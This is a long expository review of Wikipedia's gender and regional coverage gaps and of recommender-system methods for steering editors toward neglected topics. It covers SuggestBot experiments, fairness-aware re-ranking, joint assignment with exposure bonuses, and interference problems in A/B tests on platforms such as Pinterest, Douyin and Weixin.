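Women's share of all biographies on English Wikipedia has risen slowly. Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone* reports that it was about 15.5% in 2015, when WikiProject Women in Red began writing articles about women who lacked them. The share was 18.5% in the 2020 data of Houtti and colleagues, and it passed 20% in December 2024. By 20 June 2026 it had reached 20.38% of 2,135,812 biographies, according to Women in Red. These figures cover biographies of any quality, so they can't confirm or refute the projection for featured articles.

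What editors add has changed more than the slow rise suggests. Smith reports 408,183 biographies of women out of 2,040,570 in December 2024, and Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red reports 430,722 out of 2,119,863 in March 2026. The total grew by 79,293 and the number about women by 22,539, so women made up about 28% of the increase. The volunteers used different tools for the two counts, which may account for a little of the difference.

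Even so, when 28% of new biographies are about women, women's share of all biographies rises very slowly, because there are already more than two million. If biographies continued to be added at the same rate and with the same mix, that share would take about 45 years to reach 25%. If half the new biographies were about women, it would take about six years. Evaluators should therefore report the composition of both new work and the whole encyclopedia, since a recommender can substantially change the first long before the second changes much.

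In some fields the gap has reversed. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar's census of 5,825 biology professors at major American research universities. The women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. Editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. Some of those editors might have written them anyway, but the share is large enough to suggest that organised volunteers can change a field's coverage.

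Which gender counts as under-represented also depends on the baseline. The census includes 2,104 women and 3,721 men, so even with a 25% higher chance of a biography, women would be the subjects of only about 41% of the biographies. Women are still under-represented if the standard is equal numbers, but men are if it is equal chances. Among people with biographies, women had fewer publications and citations and shorter careers than men, which the researchers take to mean that men need more research output to be covered.

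New articles can also remain hard to find. Ladyzhensky's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes a study by Langrock and González-Bailón of more than 11,000 biographies, including 3,000 that two feminist groups had created or edited at edit-a-thons. The groups' articles about women were longer than men's biographies and averaged more views. But they had fewer infoboxes, the summary panels that help connect articles, and other articles mentioned women less often. A reader who followed links from a random article was much less likely to reach a woman artist than a man. An estimated 20% of Wikipedia's traffic comes through such links.

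Weak links would also lower these articles' scores under PageRank. A recommender that used PageRank to set priorities might therefore pass over a woman's biography because few articles link to it, even though the biography needs more of those links.

### Steering by topic, list and campaign

At the end of the Wikimedia Phabricator log on the edit-a-thon, the researcher recommends giving editors more filters in the short term, including filters by country, and measuring every recommender's effects on gender and geography in a standard way. The long-term recommendations are to recruit editors from more parts of the world and to link recommenders to campaigns. The researcher's reasoning is that filters help, but individual choices won't close the gaps without collective action.

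The Foundation has since built part of this. *Support for topic infrastructure work*, Isaac's staff log covering 2024 and 2025, describes a model that works out which countries an article is about. It first uses structured data, such as a person's citizenship, and then the article's links to other articles. The links can be misleading. For example, one plant grows in Italy and France, but its article has more links connected with the United States and the United Kingdom, because organisations there maintain plant databases. A filter that only counted links would have offered the article to people who wanted to improve coverage of the wrong countries.

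To reduce such errors, Isaac gave less weight to countries that many articles link to. The model also assigned a country to an article only if at least three links, making up at least a quarter of the total, were to that country. This rule excludes some articles that concern many countries, such as the one on the Second World War, but Isaac considered that acceptable for a tool that helps people find something to edit. The model exceeded both of its targets, which were to get more than 70% of its country labels right and to find more than half of the articles about a country. By mid-2025 the country labels were available in Wikipedia's search system, and the team behind Content Translation, which suggests articles to translate, was working on a filter that used them.

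Lists are another way to steer what the collection becomes. Isaac's log describes work on letting organisers build lists of articles and use them as filters in Content Translation. *From Overwhelming Lists to Bite-Sized Edits* presents the Microtask Generator, which takes articles from a category and lets the organiser of an edit-a-thon filter them by task, topic and geography. Tools like these let a group with an agreed goal control the pool of candidates, while its members still choose what they like from it.

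Personalisation remains popular with individual editors. *Suggested edits feed*, a Wikimedia Foundation proposal to base suggestions on people's interests and editing history, reports that articles on familiar topics were one of the two features newcomers wanted most. The Foundation declined the proposal. Its work on shared topics has also had difficulties. In September 2025 Isaac marked the planned update of the topic categories as stalled. Many teams would have benefited from the update, but none was responsible for the topic model or able to lead the work.

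## Choosing recommendations jointly

Editors tend to prefer suggestions on subjects they know, while a community may want more work on subjects that few editors would pick. Software can reduce this conflict by choosing everyone's suggestions together, so that neglected subjects go to the editors who mind them least.

Suppose four editors get one suggestion each, and the community wants half of all suggestions to be about film, a neglected topic. Each editor accepts a military history suggestion with probability 0.10. They accept a film suggestion with probabilities 0.09, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, so switching an editor to film reduces expected edits by 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.08 respectively.

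Giving film to editors 1 and 2 meets the target with the smallest loss, reducing the expected total from 0.40 edits to 0.37. Giving every editor film half the time would reduce the total by 0.08 edits, because half the film suggestions would go to the two editors who seldom accept them. It would also yield fewer expected edits on film, 0.12 instead of 0.17. A developer might still think the equal split fairer, and SuggestBot's added filters similarly reserved the same share of each editor's suggestions.

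### One bonus for everyone

The system can find the cheaper assignment without comparing editors. It adds the same bonus to the score of every film suggestion, and gives each editor whichever suggestion then scores higher. With a bonus of 0.03, the result is:

| Editor | Military history | Film | Film with bonus | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | Film |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | Film |
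| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Military history |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Military history |

Any bonus between 0.02 and 0.05 works. Below 0.02, editor 2 would go back to military history, and above 0.05, editor 3 would switch to film.

No other assignment that meets the target can produce more expected edits. Each editor gets their highest-scoring suggestion, so the four scores add up to the highest possible total, 0.43. Two bonuses account for 0.06 of that, which leaves 0.37 expected edits. Any other assignment with two film suggestions would include the same two bonuses, so it couldn't have more than 0.37 expected edits. An assignment with three or four film suggestions would include more bonuses, so it would have fewer than 0.37.

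More generally, let $a(u,i)$ be the probability that user $u$ accepts item $i$, and let $g(i)$ be 1 for items in the favoured group and 0 for all others. The system gives each user the item with the highest value of

$$a(u,i) + b\,g(i)$$

The bonus $b$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Its value depends on all the users, but once the developer has set it, the system can choose for each user separately. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a common constraint is that each group must get a minimum exposure, averaged over all users. In *The Attention Market*, Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for penalties on unequal exposure. The best joint solution is the same as letting each user choose by relevance minus a "price" for the item's group, with the same prices for everyone. Their proof requires each further step away from balance to add at least as much to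 the penalty as the last.

The calculation also shows how many edits a more ambitious target would require. Getting one film suggestion among the four takes 0.01 edits, two take 0.03, three take 0.08 and four take 0.16. A community that knew these figures might settle for two, since going from two to three would take another 0.05 edits, more than it took to get the first two.

A single bonus fails when the editors are too similar, because they all switch topics at once. The system then has to either stop after two film suggestions or choose two editors by lottery.

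### Adjusting the bonus while the system runs

A live system doesn't know in advance who will visit, so it has to find the bonus as it goes along. One simple rule raises the bonus after each suggestion outside the favoured group and lowers it after each suggestion within it:

$$b_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; b + \eta\,(q - x)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the target share, $x$ is 1 if the last suggestion was in the favoured group and 0 if not, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose the four editors visit in order, again and again, with $q = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.01$. Each suggestion then moves the bonus by 0.005:

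| Round | Bonus at the start | Editors who get film | Bonus at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.030 |
| 3 and later | 0.030 | 1 and 2 | 0.030 |

By the third round, the system has reached the assignment that meets the target with the smallest loss, and it needs to store only the current bonus. But it misses the target in the first two rounds. If there were no suitable film articles, the bonus would keep rising with no effect, so it makes sense to set a maximum.

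Researchers have built more elaborate versions for many groups. *FARE* (2026) describes an earlier system, P-MMF, that tracks the exposure of each provider, meaning whoever supplies the items. P-MMF is designed to help the provider with the least exposure. It stops recommending items from any provider that has used up its allocation, so users who arrive late may miss highly relevant items.

Xu and colleagues tested P-MMF and four other methods in more than 20 settings and found that the ranking of the methods changed a good deal from one setting to another. Their own method, ManifoldRank, lowers the scores of groups that have already received a lot. The reduction is larger for users whose predicted interests are spread over many items and smaller for users who strongly prefer a few.

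The experiments compared the methods on seven datasets from Amazon, the games shop Steam and an online advertising service, with each method tuned to keep nDCG above 99% of its original value. ManifoldRank did best in 41 of 42 comparisons, although its lead was sometimes tiny. For lists of ten, its Gini coefficient between groups was 0.6608 on the Steam data, against 0.6612 for the closest rival, and 0.707 on the advertising data, against 0.762. These coefficients are still high, so the pool of recommendations can remain far from equal when the loss of accuracy is limited to 1%.

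*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) applies an exposure constraint during training, when a neural network learns to rank items while keeping the difference in average exposure between two groups below 0.015. The measured difference varies between small batches of training data, so the limit is stricter in training than in evaluation. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) deals with providers who need different amounts of exposure. An exact solution would require comparing every possible order of the items, which is infeasible on a large platform, so the method takes the largest immediate gain at each step.

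The same mathematics can serve commercial aims. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a production system that divides limited exposure between exploratory items and items that people are likely to buy. Its constraints keep total sales revenue above a target and the number of displayed items within a range. The engineers derive a solution with multipliers, but simplify it to a yes-or-no decision for each item because the system has to respond quickly.

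### Promoting items that few people see

Several older methods try to broaden the pool without a target for each group. In *Improving aggregate recommendation diversity using ranking-based techniques* (2012), Gediminas Adomavicius and YoungOk Kwon re-rank the items that are good enough for the user. Suppose a user's candidates are a hit film with a predicted rating of 4.9 stars and 2,000 ratings from other people, a lesser-known film with 4.6 stars and 40 ratings, and an obscure film with 3.9 stars and 5 ratings. The developer sets a threshold of 4.5 stars and sorts the films above it from the fewest ratings to the most. The lesser-known film comes first, then the hit. The obscure film has the fewest ratings, but it stays last because it is below the threshold.

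Re-ranking is fast because it only requires sorting, and a higher threshold brings the lists closer to the original ones. But the system still makes each list separately. If the lesser-known film is above the threshold for 500 users, it could come first in all 500 lists.

Adomavicius and Kwon (2011), in *Maximizing Aggregate Recommendation Diversity*, compared re-ranking with a joint method. The joint method links each user to every film with a high enough predicted rating. It then looks for the largest set of user–film pairs in which no film appears twice and no user has more films than the list allows. In their illustration, six users get one film each. After five users have been given films, all four films linked to the sixth are taken. The method moves user 1 from film 2 to film 6 and gives film 2 to the sixth user, so all six see different films. When it can't add more new films, it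 fills the remaining places with the films that have the highest predicted ratings.

They tested the methods on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, with 2,830 users and 1,919 films. In this test, re-ranking put the lowest acceptable predicted ratings first instead of the rarest films. For lists of five, with a nearest-neighbour method supplying the predictions, the results were:

| Method | Average predicted rating | Different films recommended |
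|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 4.36 | 190 |
| Random choice above a threshold | 4.31 | 582 |
| Re-ranking | 4.31 | 648 |
| Joint matching | 4.31 | 1,563 |

At the same small loss, the joint method recommended more than twice as many films as re-ranking, which was only slightly better than choosing at random. The calculation took less than 90 seconds on the largest test, although larger platforms would need much more time. *Optimization-based approaches for maximizing aggregate recommendation diversity* (2014) added a simpler greedy method and one based on integer programming.

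Joint matching has the same weakness as catalogue coverage, because showing a film a second time adds nothing to the score. The search for new films filled only about 1,563 of the 14,150 places in the 2,830 lists. Ordinary ranking filled the other 89%, possibly with the same popular films. The method is better suited to completeness, one of the criteria that Houtti and colleagues found in Wikipedia editors' discussions. If the program matched editors with countries, it would cover as many countries as the editors' interests allowed.

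### Finding good items with few recommendations

*FairMatch* presents an algorithm by Masoud Mansoury and colleagues that looks for items that are relevant but rarely recommended. It starts with lists that are longer than users will see, with perhaps 50 items each, and gives every link between an item and a user a weight:

$$w = \alpha \times \text{number of lists with the item} + (1-\alpha)\times\text{the item's rank for this user}$$

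The program first rescales the number of lists to the same range as the ranks. An item has low weights if it appears in few lists but near the top of them.

The program then treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and sends the same flow to every item, which passes it on to users. If an item receives 15 units and its two pipes can carry only 8 and 4, it has to send 3 back. This happens to items with low weights, so the program selects them, removes them from the network and repeats the process. Finally, it takes each user's ordinary top ten, removes the items that appear most often across all users' lists, and adds the selected items that suit that user.

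Mansoury and colleagues tested it on product ratings from the review site Epinions and on film ratings from MovieLens. These are the results for lists of ten, with candidates from a nearest-neighbour method:

| Candidates per user | Epinions: precision | Epinions: coverage | MovieLens: precision | MovieLens: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 0.045 | 46.4% | 0.196 | 10.7% |
| 20 | 0.044 | 67.0% | 0.193 | 13.9% |
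| 50 | 0.038 | 90.8% | 0.184 | 18.6% |
| 100 | 0.029 | 98.1% | 0.170 | 23.6% |

With 20 candidates, precision falls by about 2% on both datasets. With 100, it falls by 36% on Epinions and 13% on MovieLens. On Epinions with 50 candidates, the algorithm reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.925 to 0.732. The method from *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity*, which sets a target for how often each item appears, achieved the same Gini coefficient with higher precision (0.041 versus 0.038) but lower coverage. An explicit target can therefore be better when the aim is an even distribution.

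The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the effect of $\alpha$. Judging by the formula and the description of the experiment, a higher value should favour rare items, but in the reported results a higher value increased precision and reduced diversity. Anyone using the algorithm should test different values of $\alpha$ on their own data.

A follow-up, *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), found that all the re-ranking methods it tested lost some precision. FairMatch generally did well at getting items into at least one list, but other methods sometimes got more items into at least five lists. Some of the newly covered items therefore had very little exposure.

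### Matching neglected items to open-minded users

Another approach is to identify users who are likely to welcome something different. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, give a bonus to items from providers not yet on a user's list, and make it larger for users with varied histories. Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking*, use entropy to measure a user's tolerance for variety separately for each item feature.

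The main example is Kiva, a website where people lend to borrowers around the world. Suppose a lender has made three loans, all to women in Africa, for agriculture, health and clothing. The entropy of these loans is 0 for region and gender but 1.58 bits for economic sector. The lender might therefore agree to lend to an African woman for education, if education is underfunded, but would be less likely to lend to a man in Asia for livestock.

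The algorithm takes the 200 items with the highest predicted relevance for a user and builds a list of ten, one item at a time. At each step, it lowers the scores of items that resemble those already on the list. Similarity counts for more in features where the user tolerates variety, and in categories that the operator wants to promote. On Kiva, Sonboli and colleagues chose 23 countries and 5 loan purposes that each made up less than 1% of the data. They ran a second test on films, where the promoted categories included horror and films from Hong Kong. The table gives the share of recommendations in the promoted categories:

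| | Kiva, 1% loss of nDCG | Kiva, 3% loss | Films, 1% loss | Films, 3% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion only | 14.0% | 17.0% | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| Promotion and tolerance | 16.8% | 22.8% | 36.6% | 41.3% |

Personalisation clearly helped, but even the best result on Kiva gave the promoted loans only about two places in ten. Some categories gained nothing from any of the algorithms because they were rarely among a user's 200 candidates. The same kind of shortage affected SuggestBot's filters. *FARE* cites work by Jaenich and colleagues that addresses this shortage by adding items from under-represented groups to the candidates before ranking begins.

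The algorithm also makes each list separately, so the operator still has to check the pool and adjust the weights. A user's narrow history may reflect earlier recommendations rather than narrow tastes.

### How to read the accuracy losses

The losses in these experiments are not directly comparable because the researchers measured accuracy differently. Adomavicius and Kwon used the average predicted rating, which had a correlation of about 0.97 with precision in their data. Xu and colleagues calculated nDCG from the original recommender's relevance scores, so keeping 99% of it means keeping 99% of the relevance that recommender had predicted. Mansoury and colleagues checked recommendations against ratings hidden from the program.

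Hidden ratings probably exaggerate how much promoting rare items reduces accuracy, because offline tests count recommended items that the user never came across as mistakes. Predicted scores may understate the reduction, since predictions for rare items rely on less data.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how many good substitutes there are. Ekstrand and Kluver found that book lists could include equal numbers of women and men as authors with little loss of accuracy, presumably because most readers had plenty of suitable books by both. Editor 4, who accepts only 2% of film suggestions, has no such substitutes.

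### Who bears the cost

Under joint selection, editors 1 and 2 bear the whole loss from the film target because they are flexible. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) describes an objection from earlier research that such methods place a disproportionate burden on flexible users and give them a reason to pretend to be less flexible. If editor 2 ignored film suggestions until the system estimated an acceptance probability of 0.04, the system would give film to editor 3 instead. Editor 2 would be better off, but the true loss would double from 0.03 edits to 0.06. Burke and colleagues note that suppliers may similarly misrepresent their items to gain an advantage.

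One reply is that flexible users lose little. Giving every editor the same share of film suggestions would spread the losses less evenly, because editor 4 would lose 0.04 edits, eight times as much as editor 1. Liu and Burke add that people with varied tastes may enjoy discovering new things, in which case a more varied list would hardly burden them. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* shows that the loss also shrinks when users' tastes differ more. If two of the four editors preferred film to military history, meeting the target would not reduce the number of edits.

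These replies are fairly convincing for Wikipedia, where editors can ignore any suggestion and have little to gain from deceiving the system. They are weaker where a recommendation affects someone's income or health, or where the same people make small sacrifices year after year. A developer can then limit the largest loss. In the example, the lowest possible limit is about 0.012 edits per editor. To stay within it, the system would give film to editor 1 every time, editor 2 61% of the time, editor 3 24% and editor 4 15%:

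| Expected edits lost | Lowest total cost | Film half the time for everyone | Smallest maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Editor 2 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Editor 3 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Editor 4 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.046 |

The compromise costs 0.016 edits more than the cheapest assignment, but it reduces the worst individual loss by about 40%.

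Some algorithms pursue both goals. *Equity by Design?* (2026) sets a minimum exposure for every producer and, in one version, combines it with conditional value at risk, a measure that focuses on the users with the largest losses. *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets* (2020) shows that achieving any one of fairness to groups of users, fairness to items and diversity doesn't guarantee the other two. Its algorithm first calculates the probability that each item should have of appearing at each position to be fair to both users and items. It then converts these probabilities into a probability distribution over complete rankings, chosen to make the rankings diverse.

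This kind of lottery meets its targets only on average. If the system drew separately for each of the four editors, film would get just one suggestion about a quarter of the time. The system can avoid this by always giving film to editor 1 and using a single draw to pick exactly one of the other three, with chances of 61%, 24% and 15%.

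## Testing such recommendations on live platforms

Choosing recommendations jointly helps only if people accept them. The main practical objection to global evaluation is that people will ignore recommendations chosen for the good of the whole. This objection is especially serious on Wikipedia, where accepting one means doing unpaid work.

Early research gives some support to personalized recommendations. In a 2007 study by Cosley and colleagues, SuggestBot's personal suggestions had a fourfold advantage over random ones. Wulczyn and colleagues found a smaller advantage on French Wikipedia. They randomly divided the 300,000 most important missing articles into three equal groups. In June 2015 they emailed five suggestions to each of about 12,000 editors who knew English. Half received articles from the first group that matched their interests, and the other half received random articles from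 the second. The researchers suggested no articles from the third group.

| Articles | Number | Created within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to an editor's interests | 30,055 | 1.05% |
| Sent to a random editor | 30,145 | 0.59% |
| Not suggested to anyone | 100,000 | 0.32% |

Matching articles to editors' interests clearly mattered, but random suggestions also raised the creation rate by more than 80% compared with no suggestion. The resulting articles were not poor either. Editors deleted 6.1% of them within three months, compared with 27.5% of all new articles on French Wikipedia, although articles on important subjects were probably less likely to be deleted anyway.

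### How SuggestBot fills its list

SuggestBot sends an editor 30 articles, either once on request or at regular intervals. It uses three algorithms, each of which ranks at least 1,000 candidates, and takes one article from each ranking in turn. It goes down the ranking until it finds an article that needs the right kind of work and that it has not recently suggested to that editor. For example, six of the 30 articles must need more sources, and others must need expansion or cleanup. On average, SuggestBot rejects 461 candidates before it finds a suitable one, so even its ordinary suggestions often rank far below the editor's closest matches.

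Houtti and colleagues first analysed 82,650 suggestions that SuggestBot made to 375 active editors in 2021. They counted a suggestion as successful if the editor changed the article within 30 days. Their statistical model allowed for differences between editors, and for the type of task, the quality of the article and the age of the editor's account.

The odds of success were about 48% higher for biographies of women than for biographies of men, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 86%. The odds were about 11% lower for articles about the Global South than for articles about the Global North, but the difference was not statistically significant.

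These editors were evidently not avoiding women's biographies. But the analysis covers only biographies that SuggestBot selected for their relevance. A system that promotes women's biographies has to go further down its rankings, to articles that match the editor less well.

### The 2022 experiment

To test the effect of this loss of relevance, Houtti and colleagues ran an experiment from 7 September to 31 December 2022, covering 39,990 suggestions to 281 editors. For a random 55% of the places in each list, SuggestBot used one of three extra filters. Two were the gender and Global South filters already described. The third allowed only articles from 11 WikiProjects on important topics, such as medicine, education and climate change.

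Half of these places went to articles that passed the filter, and the other half to controls. To choose a control, SuggestBot found the first article that passed the filter and then took the next suitable article below it that did not. The control for a woman's biography was therefore similarly relevant but on a different subject. This let the researchers separate editors' reactions to the subject from their reactions to a poorer match.

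Editors received an unlabeled mixture of ordinary suggestions, filtered suggestions and controls. Because SuggestBot sometimes found no suitable article for a filter, ordinary suggestions made up 49.5% of the total instead of the planned 45%.

| Filter | Suggestions | Edited | Candidates rejected per suggestion | Odds of an edit relative to ordinary suggestions (95% interval) | Odds relative to controls |
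|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people | 3,781 | 57 (1.5%) | 865 | 0.89 (0.66–1.19) | 1.31 |
| Global South | 3,284 | 50 (1.5%) | 697 | 0.89 (0.64–1.23) | 1.02 |
| Important topics | 3,361 | 37 (1.1%) | 789 | 0.88 (0.69–1.12) | 1.39 |

None of the differences in odds was statistically significant. The estimates suggest that editors were slightly less likely to accept filtered suggestions than ordinary ones, but no less likely than equally distant controls. If so, the poorer match, rather than the subject, put some editors off.

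The mixture of work also changed:

| | Share of suggestions, late 2021 | Share of suggestions, late 2022 | Share of edited suggestions, late 2021 | Share of edited suggestions, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, among biographies | 23.0% | 41.7% | 30.0% | 40.5% |
| Global South, among articles about one region | 27.7% | 30.9% | 22.3% | 29.3% |
| Important topics, among all articles | 9.7% | 16.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% |

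Women's share of the suggested biographies rose by 18.7 percentage points, but their share of the edited ones rose by only 10.5. In 2021 women had a larger share of the edited biographies than of the suggested ones, and in 2022 the two shares were almost equal. The additional biographies of women were probably less attractive to editors than those SuggestBot would have chosen by relevance alone. The result for the Global South is harder to explain, because its share of edited articles rose by more than twice as much as its share of suggestions. Some of that increase was probably due to chance or to a trend unrelated to the filter.

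### How large a loss the results allow

Houtti and colleagues conclude that editors are willing to work on under-represented subjects at about the usual rate. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because only 57 of the gender filter's suggestions led to an edit.

The reported coefficient for the gender filter is −0.12, with a t-value of −0.80. The coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and dividing it by the t-value gives a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is therefore

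$$e^{-0.12\,\pm\,1.96\times 0.15}\approx 0.66 \text{ to } 1.19$$

If editors act on 15 of every 1,000 ordinary suggestions, they might act on about 10 to 18 of every 1,000 suggestions from the gender filter. The experiment rules out a collapse in interest, but not a drop of a third.

Even a loss of that size would have had little effect on the total, because the gender filter supplied fewer than one in ten suggestions. Losing a third of the edits from those suggestions would reduce the total number of edits SuggestBot prompts by about 3%. If the filter supplied half of every list, the same proportional loss would reduce the total by about 17%, and the actual reduction could be larger because SuggestBot would have to use articles even further down its rankings. The results therefore support modest filters much better than aggressive ones.

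Another difficulty is that the suggestions in a list compete for the same editor's time. Suppose an editor always improves one article per list. If they choose the new biography, they pass over an ordinary suggestion they would otherwise have improved. The groups could then have similar success rates even if the experiment had changed how appealing the lists were as a whole.

Editors acted on 1.5% of all suggestions during the experiment, down from 2.0% in the same months of 2021. But uptake had already fallen before the experiment began, from 1.6% in August 2021 to 1.2% in August 2022. In both years it then rose by about a quarter between August and the autumn. This suggests that the experiment did little harm overall, though comparing against a separate group of editors with unchanged lists would have been a better test.

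The editors had also chosen to use SuggestBot. Yuan, Cosley and colleagues, in *The diffusion of a task recommendation system to facilitate contributions*, found that editors' individual characteristics and social ties both influenced who adopted the tool. Editors who have never asked for suggestions might respond differently.

### Extra work or diverted work

SuggestBot's suggestions led to 1,090 edits in almost four months. At some 5 million edits a month, English Wikipedia would have received about 19 million in that time, so the suggestions accounted for roughly one edit in 17,000. About a third of the 1,090 edits changed an article's main content, while many others only changed templates, such as maintenance notices. The experiment shows that a recommender can influence what its users edit, but the experiment was far too small to change Wikipedia's composition.

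Some of these edits might have happened anyway, since SuggestBot looks for articles similar to those an editor already works on. Wikipedia could measure this by withholding a few suggestions at random and counting how many of those articles the editors changed anyway. The French experiment had a comparable group, and its figures imply that about 30% of the articles created after a matched suggestion would have appeared without one.

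Editors may also have taken time away from other articles. Houtti and colleagues did not test for this, but Wulczyn and colleagues did a partial check. In the month before their emails, editors created 0.36% of the 300,000 missing articles, slightly more than the 0.32% of unsuggested articles created during the test. If the emails caused that whole drop, and it affected all of the roughly 240,000 articles that the emails did not suggest, they prevented about 90 articles from being created. They also led to about 275 more articles than the earlier rate would have produced, so about two-thirds of the gain would remain. The check covers only the creation of missing articles, so editors may still have spent less time improving existing ones.

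Diverted work can still improve an encyclopedia's balance. An editor who improves a woman's biography instead of a man's adds no extra work, but shifts effort toward women's biographies. If the editor would otherwise have improved a different woman's biography, the suggestion increases neither the total work nor the share that goes to women's biographies.

### How users react on other platforms

In a related change, large commercial platforms have tested showing people more new or little-seen items. Pinterest, a site for saving and discovering images, found that its ranking models favoured older items because the models relied heavily on past engagement. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *PinEqualizer* that Pinterest's engineers reduced this bias at every stage of the system. Since 2024, these changes have contributed to a 350% increase in the number of times Pinterest shows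 fresh content and to significant long-term gains in engagement.

Pinterest checks the long-term value of showing untested items with a holdout, a group of users who see only content created before the test began. Other users can also see newer content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount of content at random so that they don't benefit just from having more to choose from. In this comparison, the long-term gain in retention outweighed the short-term losses from showing untested items.

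Other companies report small negative effects or none. Google's *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test that explored a large collection of fresh videos and reduced overall engagement by 0.05%. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports a minor short-term effect from reserving a slot for fresh content. Kwai, a short-video platform, gave 2% of exposures to a system designed for creators, and *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports that Kwai's measures of user satisfaction did not fall.

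These results make it less likely that users will reject anything but the closest match. However, they come from companies describing their own successful products, and they concern new items rather than neglected subjects. Watching a video also takes much less effort than improving an article, so acceptance on a video platform is only weak evidence about Wikipedia.

### What an ordinary A/B test misses

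Using an A/B test to predict the effect of a full launch requires assuming that the version one group of users gets does not affect the other group. Statisticians call such an effect interference. It is common in recommender tests because the groups usually share a catalogue, its creators and often the data that train the algorithms.

A live test on a small group of users can hide a shortage of items if the group can draw on the whole catalogue. Suppose Wikipedia has 1,000 active editors and 300 suitable film articles, and can suggest each article to only one person. In a test with 100 editors, everyone gets a film article. After a full launch, only 300 of the 1,000 editors can get one, so the test would have overstated the effect per editor by a factor of more than three.

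Both groups also use the same collection, so if editors in the new group improve 50 film articles, those articles are better for the old group too. This is why a test that divides only users can't measure changes in the collection, as Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. It can show that editors in the new group edited more film articles, but not what the whole encyclopedia would look like if everyone used the new system.

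Shared training data can even reverse a result. Suppose users of a music service play 100 songs a week. A new algorithm tries out unfamiliar songs, which costs each of its users 2 plays, but it also discovers hits. If everyone used it, the hits would add 5 plays per user. If half the users try it and both algorithms learn from all the data, the hits might add 3 plays for everyone:

| | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Difference |
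|---|---|---|---|
| Half the users on each | 100 − 2 + 3 = 101 | 100 + 3 = 103 | −2 |
| Everyone on one or the other | 100 − 2 + 5 = 103 | 100 | +3 |

The company would reject an algorithm that would have raised listening by 3%.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias and report signs of it in a large recommender. The test boosted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with the promoted content was higher where viewing had overlapped more with that of the boosted countries. The researchers think this happened because the old algorithm was learning from users of the new one.

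### When creators are the ones in the test

Some changes have to be tested on creators instead of users. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023) gives the example of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Douyin can't control which viewers will come across a new feature for creators. Viewers have limited time, so creators with the feature compete for attention with those who lack it.

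Suppose six equally popular musicians share 90 plays, 15 each, and the recommender divides plays in proportion to their scores. A new algorithm doubles the scores of the musicians it applies to. If a test applies it to three of them, those three get 20 plays each and the others get 10, so the algorithm appears to double a musician's plays. When it applies to all six, every score doubles and each musician still gets 15 plays, so the true effect is zero.

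*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on Weixin Channels, Tencent's short-video platform, that shows how misleading this can be. For eight days, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three separate parts. In one part, half the creators used a new algorithm for promoted videos and half used the old one. The other two parts each used only one of the algorithms, so creators using different algorithms never competed there.

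In the mixed part, the new algorithm covered half the creators but 56% of the videos shown. Its videos also reached different kinds of viewers, so correcting for the number of views was not enough. On one measure of engagement, the ordinary comparison within the mixed part showed a significant gain, but comparing the two separate parts showed a significant loss, so a company that relied on the ordinary test would have launched the worse algorithm.

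Zhan and colleagues also developed a correction that doesn't require separate parts. They model how the recommender chooses among competing videos, then estimate what would happen if all the videos used the same algorithm. The estimates were close to the results from the separate parts on all three outcomes. The method suits the last stage of a recommender, where about 15 videos compete for a place. It does not estimate how creators change their output in the long run.

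### Separating both users and content

The Weixin benchmark uses a two-sided design. Su and colleagues used a similar design, which they call a user-corpus co-diverted experiment, on a large short-video platform. Such an experiment might assign 5% of users and 5% of videos to the new system, and the same shares to the old one. Users in each group see only videos from their own group. The proportions have to match because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would have little effect on it.

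The researchers' new system reserved some places for fresh and little-seen videos. They then counted the videos that went on to attract many positive reactions without further help. Over three months, the number of such videos was about 50% higher under the new system, at thresholds from 10,000 reactions to 10 million. An ordinary A/B test could not have detected this, because both groups would have had the same successful videos. The count measures how many videos succeed, but not how they are divided among topics.

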